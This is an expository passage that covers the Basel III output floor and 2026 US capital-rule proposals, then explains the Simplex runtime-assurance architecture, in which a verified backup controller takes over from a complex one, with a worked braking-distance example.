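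Around 80 per cent of the Basel Committee's 27 member jurisdictions had the output floor in effect by October 2025, although some are still raising it in stages (Basel Committee, 2025). The United States has a stricter version for its largest banks, which must calculate their capital with both the standard weights and their own models and meet the higher requirement. According to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*, proposals from 2026 would drop the model-based calculation and use a more detailed set of standard weights.

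Mondaq's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms To Capital Requirements* (2026) adds that the agencies issued the proposals on 19 March, with comments due by 18 June, and that the largest banks would still have to meet a leverage ratio. Bautzer and Wilkes's *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (2026) reported in May that the plan had no implementation deadline. Dropping the models would not make the rules stricter overall, since Holland & Knight put the reduction in the largest banks' main capital requirement at up to 4.8 per cent. The regulators would change who estimates the risk and, separately, how much capital each unit of estimated risk requires.

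### A simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers use a version of the hard limit when a machine's best controller, such as a neural network, is too complicated to verify. In the *Simplex architecture*, a complex controller normally runs the machine, a simpler, verified one stands by, and a decision module chooses between them. The Boeing 777 uses the same idea, according to *Certified Control* (2021). Its main controller is complex, and a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747 keeps the aircraft within the limits of that design. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that prevents aircraft from hitting the ground. Its backup is a predefined roll-and-pull maneuver.

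The switching rule depends on the backup controller's abilities, not on how uncertain the complex controller is. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to set it:

1. Define the *admissible* states, which satisfy every safety limit.
2. Within these, find the *recoverable* states, from which the backup controller can keep the machine in recoverable states from then on.
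3. Shrink the recoverable region by a margin, based on how fast the state can change and the time between checks.
4. Switch to the backup whenever the machine is outside this smaller region.

Suppose a car approaches a wall at 20 metres per second, and its backup controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The car needs 40 metres to stop. The decision module checks every 0.1 seconds, and the complex controller can accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared, so the car could travel 2 metres and reach 20.3 metres per second before the next check. It would then need 41.2 metres to stop, so the module has to switch to the backup when the wall is about 43 metres away. Until then the complex controller can do anything, however badly it was trained.

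The rule is safe only if the car brakes at least as hard as the designer assumed. If a wet road reduces braking to 3 metres per second squared, a car that switches at 43 metres hits the wall at about 12 metres per second. If the designer always assumes a wet road, the car has to switch at about 71 metres, which is 27 metres earlier than a dry road requires. The caution setting is now an assumption about braking, which engineers can measure on a test track without knowing anything about the complex controller.

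Some designs predict the next state instead of using a fixed margin. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the module switches to a backup controller if the complex controller's next action would take the machine out of the safe region. It hands control back only after a minimum time, so that the machine has stabilised.

The recoverable region can be hard to calculate for a complicated machine, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this as the main constraint on the switching rule. The machine switches to its backup too often if engineers underestimate the region, and the backup may take over too late if they overestimate it. Some systems use approximations calculated in advance, while others calculate during operation whether the machine could recover.

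Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need to verify the backup controller in advance. Their system checks the controllers' commands as the machine runs, and they prove that it is safe even if both controllers sometimes give unsafe commands. In one of their case studies, neural networks controlled groups of simulated F-16 aircraft without collisions. The checks need a model of how the aircraft move, so an error in that model could make them fail.

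The backup also has to keep working when the complex controller fails. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If a fault in the operating system crashes the backup controller or the decision module, the machine loses its protection, even if engineers have verified both and calculated the recoverable region correctly.
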